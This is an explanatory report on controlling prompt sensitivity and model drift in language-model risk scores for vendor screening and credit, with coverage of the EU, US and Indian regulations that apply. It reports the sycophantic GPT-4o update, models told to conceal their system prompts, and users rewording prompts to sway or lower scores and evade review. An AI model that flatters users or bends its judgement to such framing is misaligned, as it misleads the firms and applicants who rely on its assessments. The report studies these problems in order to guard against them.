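A locked prompt template can keep out useful information, such as an analyst's discovery that the founder's family owns the customs broker's holding company. But if analysts can enter any text, they can also type "I've settled on this vendor", which could sway the model.

One compromise is a separate field for evidence, where the analyst enters a fact, its source and the date. The software inserts this note into the case file, away from the instructions, and scores the vendor with and without it. If the note lowers the score from 72 to 61, a second analyst reads it before the firm approves the vendor. The first analyst could still write that the owners were "open and impressive", but the firm could see from the two scores how much the note had changed the result. If an analyst's doubts don't rest on a fact that fits the field, they can override the score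 under their own name, and the original score stays on record.

Some analysts may want to add instructions to the prompt. Warwick Business School's *Caution* cites a leaked system prompt for Claude to argue that hidden instructions lead the model to give short answers and accept the user's framing, which could distort investment analysis. It suggests countering them with lines such as "Challenge my framing where evidence warrants." The article is opinion and does not measure whether these lines help. If a firm finds that they do, the lines belong in the template, because otherwise a vendor's score depends on which analyst ran the file.

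### What to log

For each run, the log should record the prompt version, the exact text sent, the model version, the settings, the full reply, the extracted score and any override with its reason. It should also include every abandoned or repeated attempt, so that nobody can hide earlier scores by rewording the request. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes similar logs of prompts, outputs and model versions in its 2026 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

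Settings are easy to overlook. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7, as it explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A log that held only the model's name and the user's prompt would not show either change.

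### Supplier prompts that the customer cannot see

Many firms buy their scoring tool from a supplier, which writes the system prompt. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that companies generally keep system prompts private and that most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. A firm may therefore not know whether its supplier has already told the model to be cautious.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how these instructions build up in layers. The model's developer writes some and the company that builds the application adds others, and they may not see each other's instructions. The researchers tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups, placing the same information in either the system prompt or the user's message. When the models ranked groups for resource allocation, information in the system prompt could move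 the rankings further from the baseline. A supplier that moves a fact about the vendor from the case file to the system prompt might therefore change the score, even if the wording stays the same.

A published prompt may be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published for Claude with unverified leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools. The published prompts also changed often, with about 1,300 to 1,400 words added or removed per release.

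Adding one instruction to a system prompt can affect a tool's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between the agent's actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The change did not affect customers whose own software called Claude directly through its API. A firm that writes its own prompt and calls the model directly avoids this kind of change, but it has to maintain the tool itself.

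A firm that buys a finished tool can ask for several things in the contract.

| Contract term | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of changes to the model, system prompt or settings | Testing before the change takes effect |
| The right to keep the old version for a fixed period | Time to adjust the threshold or object |
| A version number with every score | Finding the vendors scored under a faulty version |
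| Inspection of the system prompt under confidentiality | Checking whether it already asks for caution |
| Permission to run test cases in bulk | Independent evaluation |

The US government offers a partial model. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to include terms on unbiased AI in new contracts for language models. Vendors may have to disclose controls they have added that modify a model's output, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025). The law firm advises vendors to demand the same information from their own suppliers.

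But when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, according to the memo as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A manufacturer has much less bargaining power than the federal government and may get only some of these terms. If the supplier won't give notice of changes, the manufacturer has to detect them itself.

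### Why an unchanged prompt is not enough

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

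OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI revised the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, a process that took about 24 hours.

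An analyst who pasted the same file and question into ChatGPT on Wednesday, Saturday and early Monday could therefore have used three different configurations. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. Its account is about ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that tools using a fixed version of the model through the API also changed.

A tested prompt can also perform worse after a planned model upgrade. Yang and colleagues checked 60 requirements, such as mentioning customer support, across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% occurred in 5.9% of cases where the prompt left the requirement unstated, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. A template that doesn't explain how to treat unnamed owners relies on the model's default, which may change in the next version. Stating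 every requirement only partly solves this, because the models followed requirements less well as the list grew, with drops of up to 19%.

A model upgrade can change which prompt works best. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), the weaker of two prompts became the better one by 8.7 percentage points of accuracy after an update. A firm that upgrades its model should retest the wordings it rejected as well as the one it uses.

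Many providers offer "pinned" model versions, which are supposed to stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, the researchers flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, almost all of which served models with public weights.

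Changes were much more common at some providers than at others. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, although about six would be expected at the average rate. Microsoft's Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models, had two changes on four endpoints. The researchers could not confirm any of the changes with the providers. Some may have come from new hardware or software, and the study doesn't show how many would have changed a risk score.

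### Reference cases after launch

The probability check costs about $0.14 a year for one endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through a popular gateway returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It finds prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one it picks. Vendors with scores near 70 are useful for the same reason, so the manufacturer should include many of them among its reference cases.

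The firm should run the reference cases on a schedule and after every change of model, prompt or data source. Suppose it runs each of 60 cases five times a week. With the repeat variance of 11 from the test example, the standard deviation of the weekly average is √(11/5) ≈ 1.5 points for one case and 1.5/√60 ≈ 0.19 points across all 60. If enough earlier runs have established the baseline, a shift of 1 point in the overall average is very unlikely to be due to chance.

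Single cases vary more. If the firm investigated whenever any case moved by 4 points, it would have a false alarm in about a third of weeks. A 6-point limit would reduce that to about 0.3% of weeks. The 300 weekly runs would cost $15 at the 5 cents per run assumed earlier.

Live scores reveal a shift more slowly. If the manufacturer scores 500 new vendors a month, it escalates about 24 with the original wording from the 10,000-vendor example and about 39 with the wording that adds 3 points. Chance typically moves the monthly figure by about 5, so the firm would need roughly a month of data to notice the shift. Unlike stored reference files, however, live scores can reveal changes in the vendors or the data. If a press database starts supplying twice as many articles, the stored files will still get their old scores. After a change of data source, the firm should therefore rebuild some reference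 files from the new source and compare the results.

The manufacturer might set these limits.

| What the firm tracks | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average reference score | Moves by more than 1 point | Review |
| Average reference score | Moves by more than 2 points | Roll back |
| Any one reference case | Moves by more than 6 points | An analyst reads the replies |
| Reference case with a sanctions match | Scores below 70 | Stop automatic approvals |
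| Share of live vendors escalated | Leaves the range expected from chance | Compare with the reference cases |
| Overrides | Double, or almost disappear | Interview analysts and check a sample |
| Flip rate on a monthly sample | More than 3 points above the repeat rate | Retest the template |

A low override rate may mean that the scores are good or that analysts have stopped checking them. Numerical limits on score shifts should depend on how those shifts affect decisions. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) follows auditing practice in allowing differences of 5% in some financial figures, but a 5% increase would take a score of 68 past 70.

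A firm can usually restore an old prompt within minutes, but it can restore an old model only if the provider still offers it. It may therefore need a second approved model or enough analysts to score vendors by hand for a while. It should also use the log to find every vendor scored under the faulty version, starting with those that narrowly avoided review.

### Tuning the prompt to the reference cases

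Even well-meaning designers who can see which reference cases fail may keep adding instructions until those cases pass, without improving how the prompt scores other vendors. In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), practitioners described an endless cycle of finding a problem, editing the prompt and testing again. They often kept their test cases as an informal list in a shared document.

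The compliance department can keep some test cases hidden from the designer and the supplier, and replace part of the set every few months. Overrides and mistakes found in live use are good sources of new cases. The department should also keep a stable core of cases so that scores remain comparable over the years. Once the designer has tuned the prompt to certain cases, they become a poor measure of accuracy, but they can still reveal a change of model. If their scores change suddenly while the prompt stays the same, something else has changed.

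### Which controls have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for detecting changes. Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method would rank the altered one as more changed about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a set of algebra questions and 67% for an earlier statistical method. A firm can therefore find out cheaply that a model has changed, but it needs its own reference cases to tell whether the change matters for vendors. The evidence for testing prompts line by line is weaker because it rests largely on a single case from Anthropic.

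The case for separate roles, approvals and version histories for prompts rests on analogy with software and with the checks banks apply to statistical models. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends access controls, change records and rollback for prompts because they work for code. Patsakis and colleagues call version control and repeated testing "natural controls", but they studied only prompt texts and did not measure the controls' effects. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), which surveyed 74 software professionals, leaves the testing of guidelines for managing prompts to future research. The Grok and GPT-4o cases don't show whether these controls work, because both companies already had a review process.

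Version histories and logs should work as well for prompts as for code, because a firm needs them to find out which text produced the broker's 72. Review by reading probably works less well for prompts than for code. A programmer can often see what a changed line of code will do, but Anthropic's 100-word limit looked harmless and passed weeks of tests. An approver can confirm by reading a new scoring prompt that it matches the firm's policy, but needs test results to know how it affects the scores.

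## What law and supervisors require

None of the main laws that govern AI risk scores in the European Union, the United States and India requires a firm to test whether rewording a prompt changes its scores. Several impose broader duties that a lawyer could read as requiring such a test, such as keeping a system consistent or giving accurate reasons for a refusal. Which duties apply depends mostly on whom the firm is scoring. For example, a person applying for a loan has rights that a company applying to be a vendor does not.

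### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Two of the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III are forms of risk scoring: evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties apply whether the score comes from a language model or a regression. Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not mention vendor due diligence, so the manufacturer's tool falls outside these duties.

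Four articles of the Act bear on wording.

| Article | What it requires | Possible consequence for wording |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | Logs help trace a changed score, but the article doesn't expressly require the full prompt |
| 14 | A design that lets people understand, oversee and override the output | A reviewer may need to know that another wording could change the score |
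| 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both | The provider may have to test several wordings |
| 26 | The firm using the system follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps the logs for at least six months | The firm may have to keep to the wordings that the provider tested |

Article 15 comes closest to a rule on prompt sensitivity. It requires consistent performance and as much resilience as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. A loan officer who phrases the same question in two ways is interacting with it, so a tool that gives the same file two different risk levels is arguably inconsistent in this sense. A lender could argue that retesting a single wording every month satisfies the consistency requirement, but the resilience requirement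 would still apply. The article's rule on manipulation is less relevant because it concerns unauthorised third parties, not employees with access to the tool.

Article 26 supports a second argument. It requires a firm that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output. Read literally, this includes the loan officer's question. A remark about wanting the loan settled by Friday is hardly relevant to creditworthiness. No court has tested either argument because these duties do not yet apply.

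The Act names automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but does not name prompt sensitivity. Article 14 requires a design that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which is a modest safeguard given how readily the participants in Anthropic's trial followed the agent.

The provider, which develops the system or puts it into use under its own name, is responsible for Articles 12, 14 and 15. The deployer, which uses the system, is responsible for Article 26. A bank that buys a finished credit scoring tool is normally only a deployer. A bank that writes its own scoring template on top of a general-purpose model is probably both, because the template turns the model into a credit scorer. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

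None of these duties was in force in December 2026. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III is December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay covers both providers and deployers and gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards could settle whether Article 15 calls for several wordings. Firms must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but that duty is far more general.

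A tool that reaches the market before the new date may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify the grace period in Article 111(2), which covers existing systems until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a rewritten prompt template would count as a significant change. If it did, a lender might keep a poor template to avoid making the tool subject to the Act.

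### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any software that processes personal data, including language models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

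In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score that the recipient "draws strongly" on to establish, carry out or end a contract. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Under that reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

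The judgment matters for any firm that has a person sign off on the model's output. If a lender's staff almost always follow the score, Article 22 may still apply despite their sign-off. But the Court considered a score that one company passed to another, so applying its reasoning to a score that a lender produces for its own staff is an inference. The older question of whether the human involvement is genuine, however, leads to much the same conclusion.

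In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It also held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which is harder to provide when the tool is prompt-sensitive. Providing a complicated formula does not meet this duty, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough.

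A lender using a scorecard can calculate such an explanation once, but a language model's answer depends on the prompt. The lender may find that a borrower refused under one wording would have passed with €3,000 less in yearly debt payments, and would have passed under another wording with no change at all. The €3,000 explanation is true only of the prompt that produced the refusal. Neither Article 22 nor these two judgments expressly require the lender to mention the second wording.

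### Bank supervision in the United States

In 2011, US bank supervisors set out their expectations for models in a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models used in controls against money laundering. The OCC's parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

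A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and the guidance doesn't mention prompts. Much of what it describes would still suit a language model, including testing alternative assumptions, validating a model before first use, watching for deterioration and having independent experts challenge the results. The same principles apply to products from outside vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code or method secret. A bank could easily treat a change in a prompt's wording as an alternative assumption to test.

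The guidance treats a logistic regression that predicts default as a model, but not a simple points table, because it excludes basic arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes language models, even though they are harder to predict than either. A bank that replaces its regression with a language model therefore loses the detailed guidance that applied to the regression.

The exclusion changes less than it seems to, because the guidance was already unenforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. Under the same footnote, banks should use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative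 tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a supervisory framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, and covers credit decisions and fraud detection. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order introduced this autumn. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It is not binding either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, but shows what examiners may consider.

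Several of those considerations are relevant to prompt wording. A bank may reassess a use after a material change, and may treat what people enter in prompts as data to govern. It may also adapt its validation to the system's "non-determinism" and its monitoring thresholds to "expected variability". Both terms most naturally refer to random variation, so a bank could address them with repeat controls alone. Examiners can still ask about wording, because the framework leaves a good deal to their judgement.

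### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, is the US law that applies most directly to a loan decision that changes with the prompt. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to request those reasons. It generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The rule is in force and applies to any method of deciding, including a language model. It covers companies as well as people, though the procedures for business credit differ somewhat.

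The official commentary to Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender cannot satisfy the regulation by writing that the applicant's score was too low or that the application failed an internal standard. The requirement is difficult to meet with a language model because, as the audit by Agarwal and colleagues showed, the model's stated reasons can be unreliable.

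Prompt sensitivity can also make a refusal harder to explain. Suppose a lender's tool refuses an applicant under one prompt and accepts the same applicant under another. The applicant's finances are only part of the reason for the refusal, since they were identical both times. Under Regulation B, the lender must give facts about the application, and there is no obvious place to say that the tool was prompted to read it cautiously. A notice could therefore list real weaknesses in the application and still omit what changed the decision. It is debatable whether such a notice is accurate, but a lender that has tested its prompt wordings is in a much better position to defend it.

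### Prosecutors' questions and the NIST profile

For a company that screens vendors, the most relevant US text is the set of questions on AI that the Department of Justice added to its guide, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, in September 2024. Prosecutors use the guide to assess a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. They may ask whether the company has controls to make sure that its AI is reliable and used only for its intended purpose, what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI, and how quickly the company can detect and correct bad decisions.

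The guide covers AI used in the compliance programme itself, which includes vendor scores. It creates no legal duty, so a company does not break the law by lacking a good answer to the guide's questions, but a poor programme can make prosecution more likely or a fine larger. The questions do not mention prompts. The reference cases that analysts have scored by hand would answer the question about a human baseline, and a test of prompt wording would help answer the one about reliability.

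The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement standards, addresses prompt sensitivity in its *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. An appendix on testing before deployment warns that prompt sensitivity is likely to widen the gap between benchmark results and performance in real use. The profile also advises organisations not to generalise about a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

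The profile is voluntary, covers all kinds of generative AI, and does not specify how many wordings to test or what flip rate is acceptable. A firm can still cite it when asking a supplier for test results, and a critic can cite it against a firm that claims nobody knew of the problem.

### Sole responsibility in India

India's securities regulator, SEBI, says little about method and focuses instead on who is responsible. Regulation 16C, which SCC Online reports came into force on February 10, 2025, applies to anyone SEBI regulates, such as stockbrokers and investment advisers. SEBI's *Securities And Exchange Board Of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) makes a firm that uses AI "solely responsible" for the output it relies on, whether it built or bought the tool and however little it uses the tool. The firm is also responsible for the security of investors' data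 and for compliance with other laws.

The definition of AI tools includes software that a firm uses internally for compliance, so the rule covers a stockbroker's language-model risk scores. SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, the memo that proposed the rule to the regulator's board, lists customer identity checks and anti-money-laundering controls among the uses of AI that brokers had reported. SEBI wrote in the memo that it expected the rule to make firms take more care when they deploy AI.

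A broker that closed an alert because of its supplier's hidden system prompt would still be responsible to SEBI, though it could try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. But Regulation 16C doesn't require testing, logging or human review, and it doesn't define a bad output. In practice, SEBI would probably have to show that the output led the broker to break another rule, such as the duty to check customers. If a score varied with the prompt's wording but caused no such breach, there might be no legal consequence.

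SEBI is preparing more detailed rules. It consulted on guiding principles for AI in June 2025. In November 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said guidelines would come soon and would cover disclosure, accountability and human oversight of critical decisions, as reported in Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). SEBI was still preparing them on November 21, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

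### One vendor and one borrower

Two cases show how unevenly these duties apply. The first is the vendor, a customs broker that goes to ordinary approval under one prompt wording and to enhanced review under another. The second is the borrower from Garcia-Lorite and Merino's test, whom the model rated "High" under some wordings although the lender's rules make the borrower a medium risk. If the lender refuses everyone rated high, the borrower would be refused under those wordings.

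| Instrument | Vendor | Borrower | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not covered | Covered | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No right for a company | Covered if the decision is automated or rests strongly on the score | In force |
| US model-risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Not covered | Excludes language models | Current, not enforceable |
| OCC framework for examiners | Not relevant to a manufacturer | Relevant if the lender is a national bank | Current, not binding |
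| Regulation B | Not a credit application | Specific and accurate reasons | In force |
| Justice Department questions | Relevant if prosecutors investigate the manufacturer | Relevant only in a criminal case against the lender | Current, creates no duty |
| NIST profile | Voluntary | Voluntary | Current |
| SEBI Regulation 16C | Only if the firm hiring the vendor is SEBI-regulated | Only if the lender is SEBI-regulated | In force |

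If the customs broker goes to enhanced review because of how the prompt was worded, it has almost no remedy under these texts. It is a company, it isn't applying for credit, and the manufacturer can generally choose its own suppliers. The former director the newspaper mentioned has more rights than the company, because the GDPR protects the director's personal data and requires it to be accurate. If the broker were a self-employed person, Article 22 might also apply, provided that losing the contract affected them significantly enough.

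The manufacturer's legal risk comes from the opposite error. Suppose a buyer rewords the request until the score drops to 68, the manufacturer hires the broker, and the broker bribes a customs officer. Prosecutors could ask who was allowed to run the tool, why the file had four scores, and whether anyone had checked the tool's reliability. Full logs would help the manufacturer show that one buyer had evaded its controls. They would also show whether the manufacturer had known for months that rewording worked and had done nothing.

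For the borrower, the law mainly addresses scores that are too high. In the EU, the borrower can already demand human intervention and an explanation if Article 22 applies. From December 2027, if the tool falls under the high-risk rules, the lender will also have to follow the provider's instructions and keep logs, and the provider will have to meet Article 15. In the United States, a refused borrower would receive a notice giving the reasons. The lender might write "excessive obligations in relation to income", a standard phrase on the sample form. Here that reason would conflict with the lender's own policy, which treats debt payments of 40% of income as a medium risk. The refusal would therefore be easier to challenge than most, because few lenders write their rules so precisely that one wording is plainly wrong.

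In both places, the borrower would have to suspect that something was wrong, because neither the explanation nor the notice would show that another prompt had produced "Medium".

### Specific tests or general duties

Some commentators want more detailed rules. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Dewan, in *AI Roulette*, argues that India needs SEBI's proposed tiered guidelines to contain the risks of opaque systems while keeping their benefits. Neither specifically calls for testing prompt wording, but prompt sensitivity strengthens their case. A firm can now tell its supervisor that it validated its tool when it measured accuracy under only one prompt. A rule requiring tests of different wordings would prevent that and give banks grounds to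 insist that their suppliers allow such tests, which are fairly cheap to run.

The opposing view is that rules written for today's models would soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that US agencies left generative AI out of their guidance for this reason, and notes that banks' other obligations still apply. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. The umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, has added to these tools by publishing questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

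A fixed test also raises technical concerns. People have to judge whether prompts are equivalent, so a rule requiring ten equivalent wordings would invite firms to submit ten near-copies. A single limit on the flip rate would be strict for a lender with many borderline applicants and lax for one with few. And suppliers would tune their prompts to any published set of test cases.

Most of these objections are to a fixed pass mark, not to testing. A supervisor could instead require a lender to report which prompt wordings it tried, who judged them equivalent, how often decisions changed between wordings, and how often they changed when the prompt stayed the same. The EU's forthcoming standards would be a good place for this requirement. An examiner could then question wordings that are nearly identical, or decisions that change unusually often, even if the law sets no threshold for either.

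The case for such a requirement is stronger for credit than for vendor screening. A refused borrower cannot rerun the lender's tool with a different prompt, so only the lender or its supervisor is likely to find out that the prompt's wording decided the outcome. A manufacturer that hires a corrupt broker may be held responsible, so it has a reason to test its prompts even without a rule.
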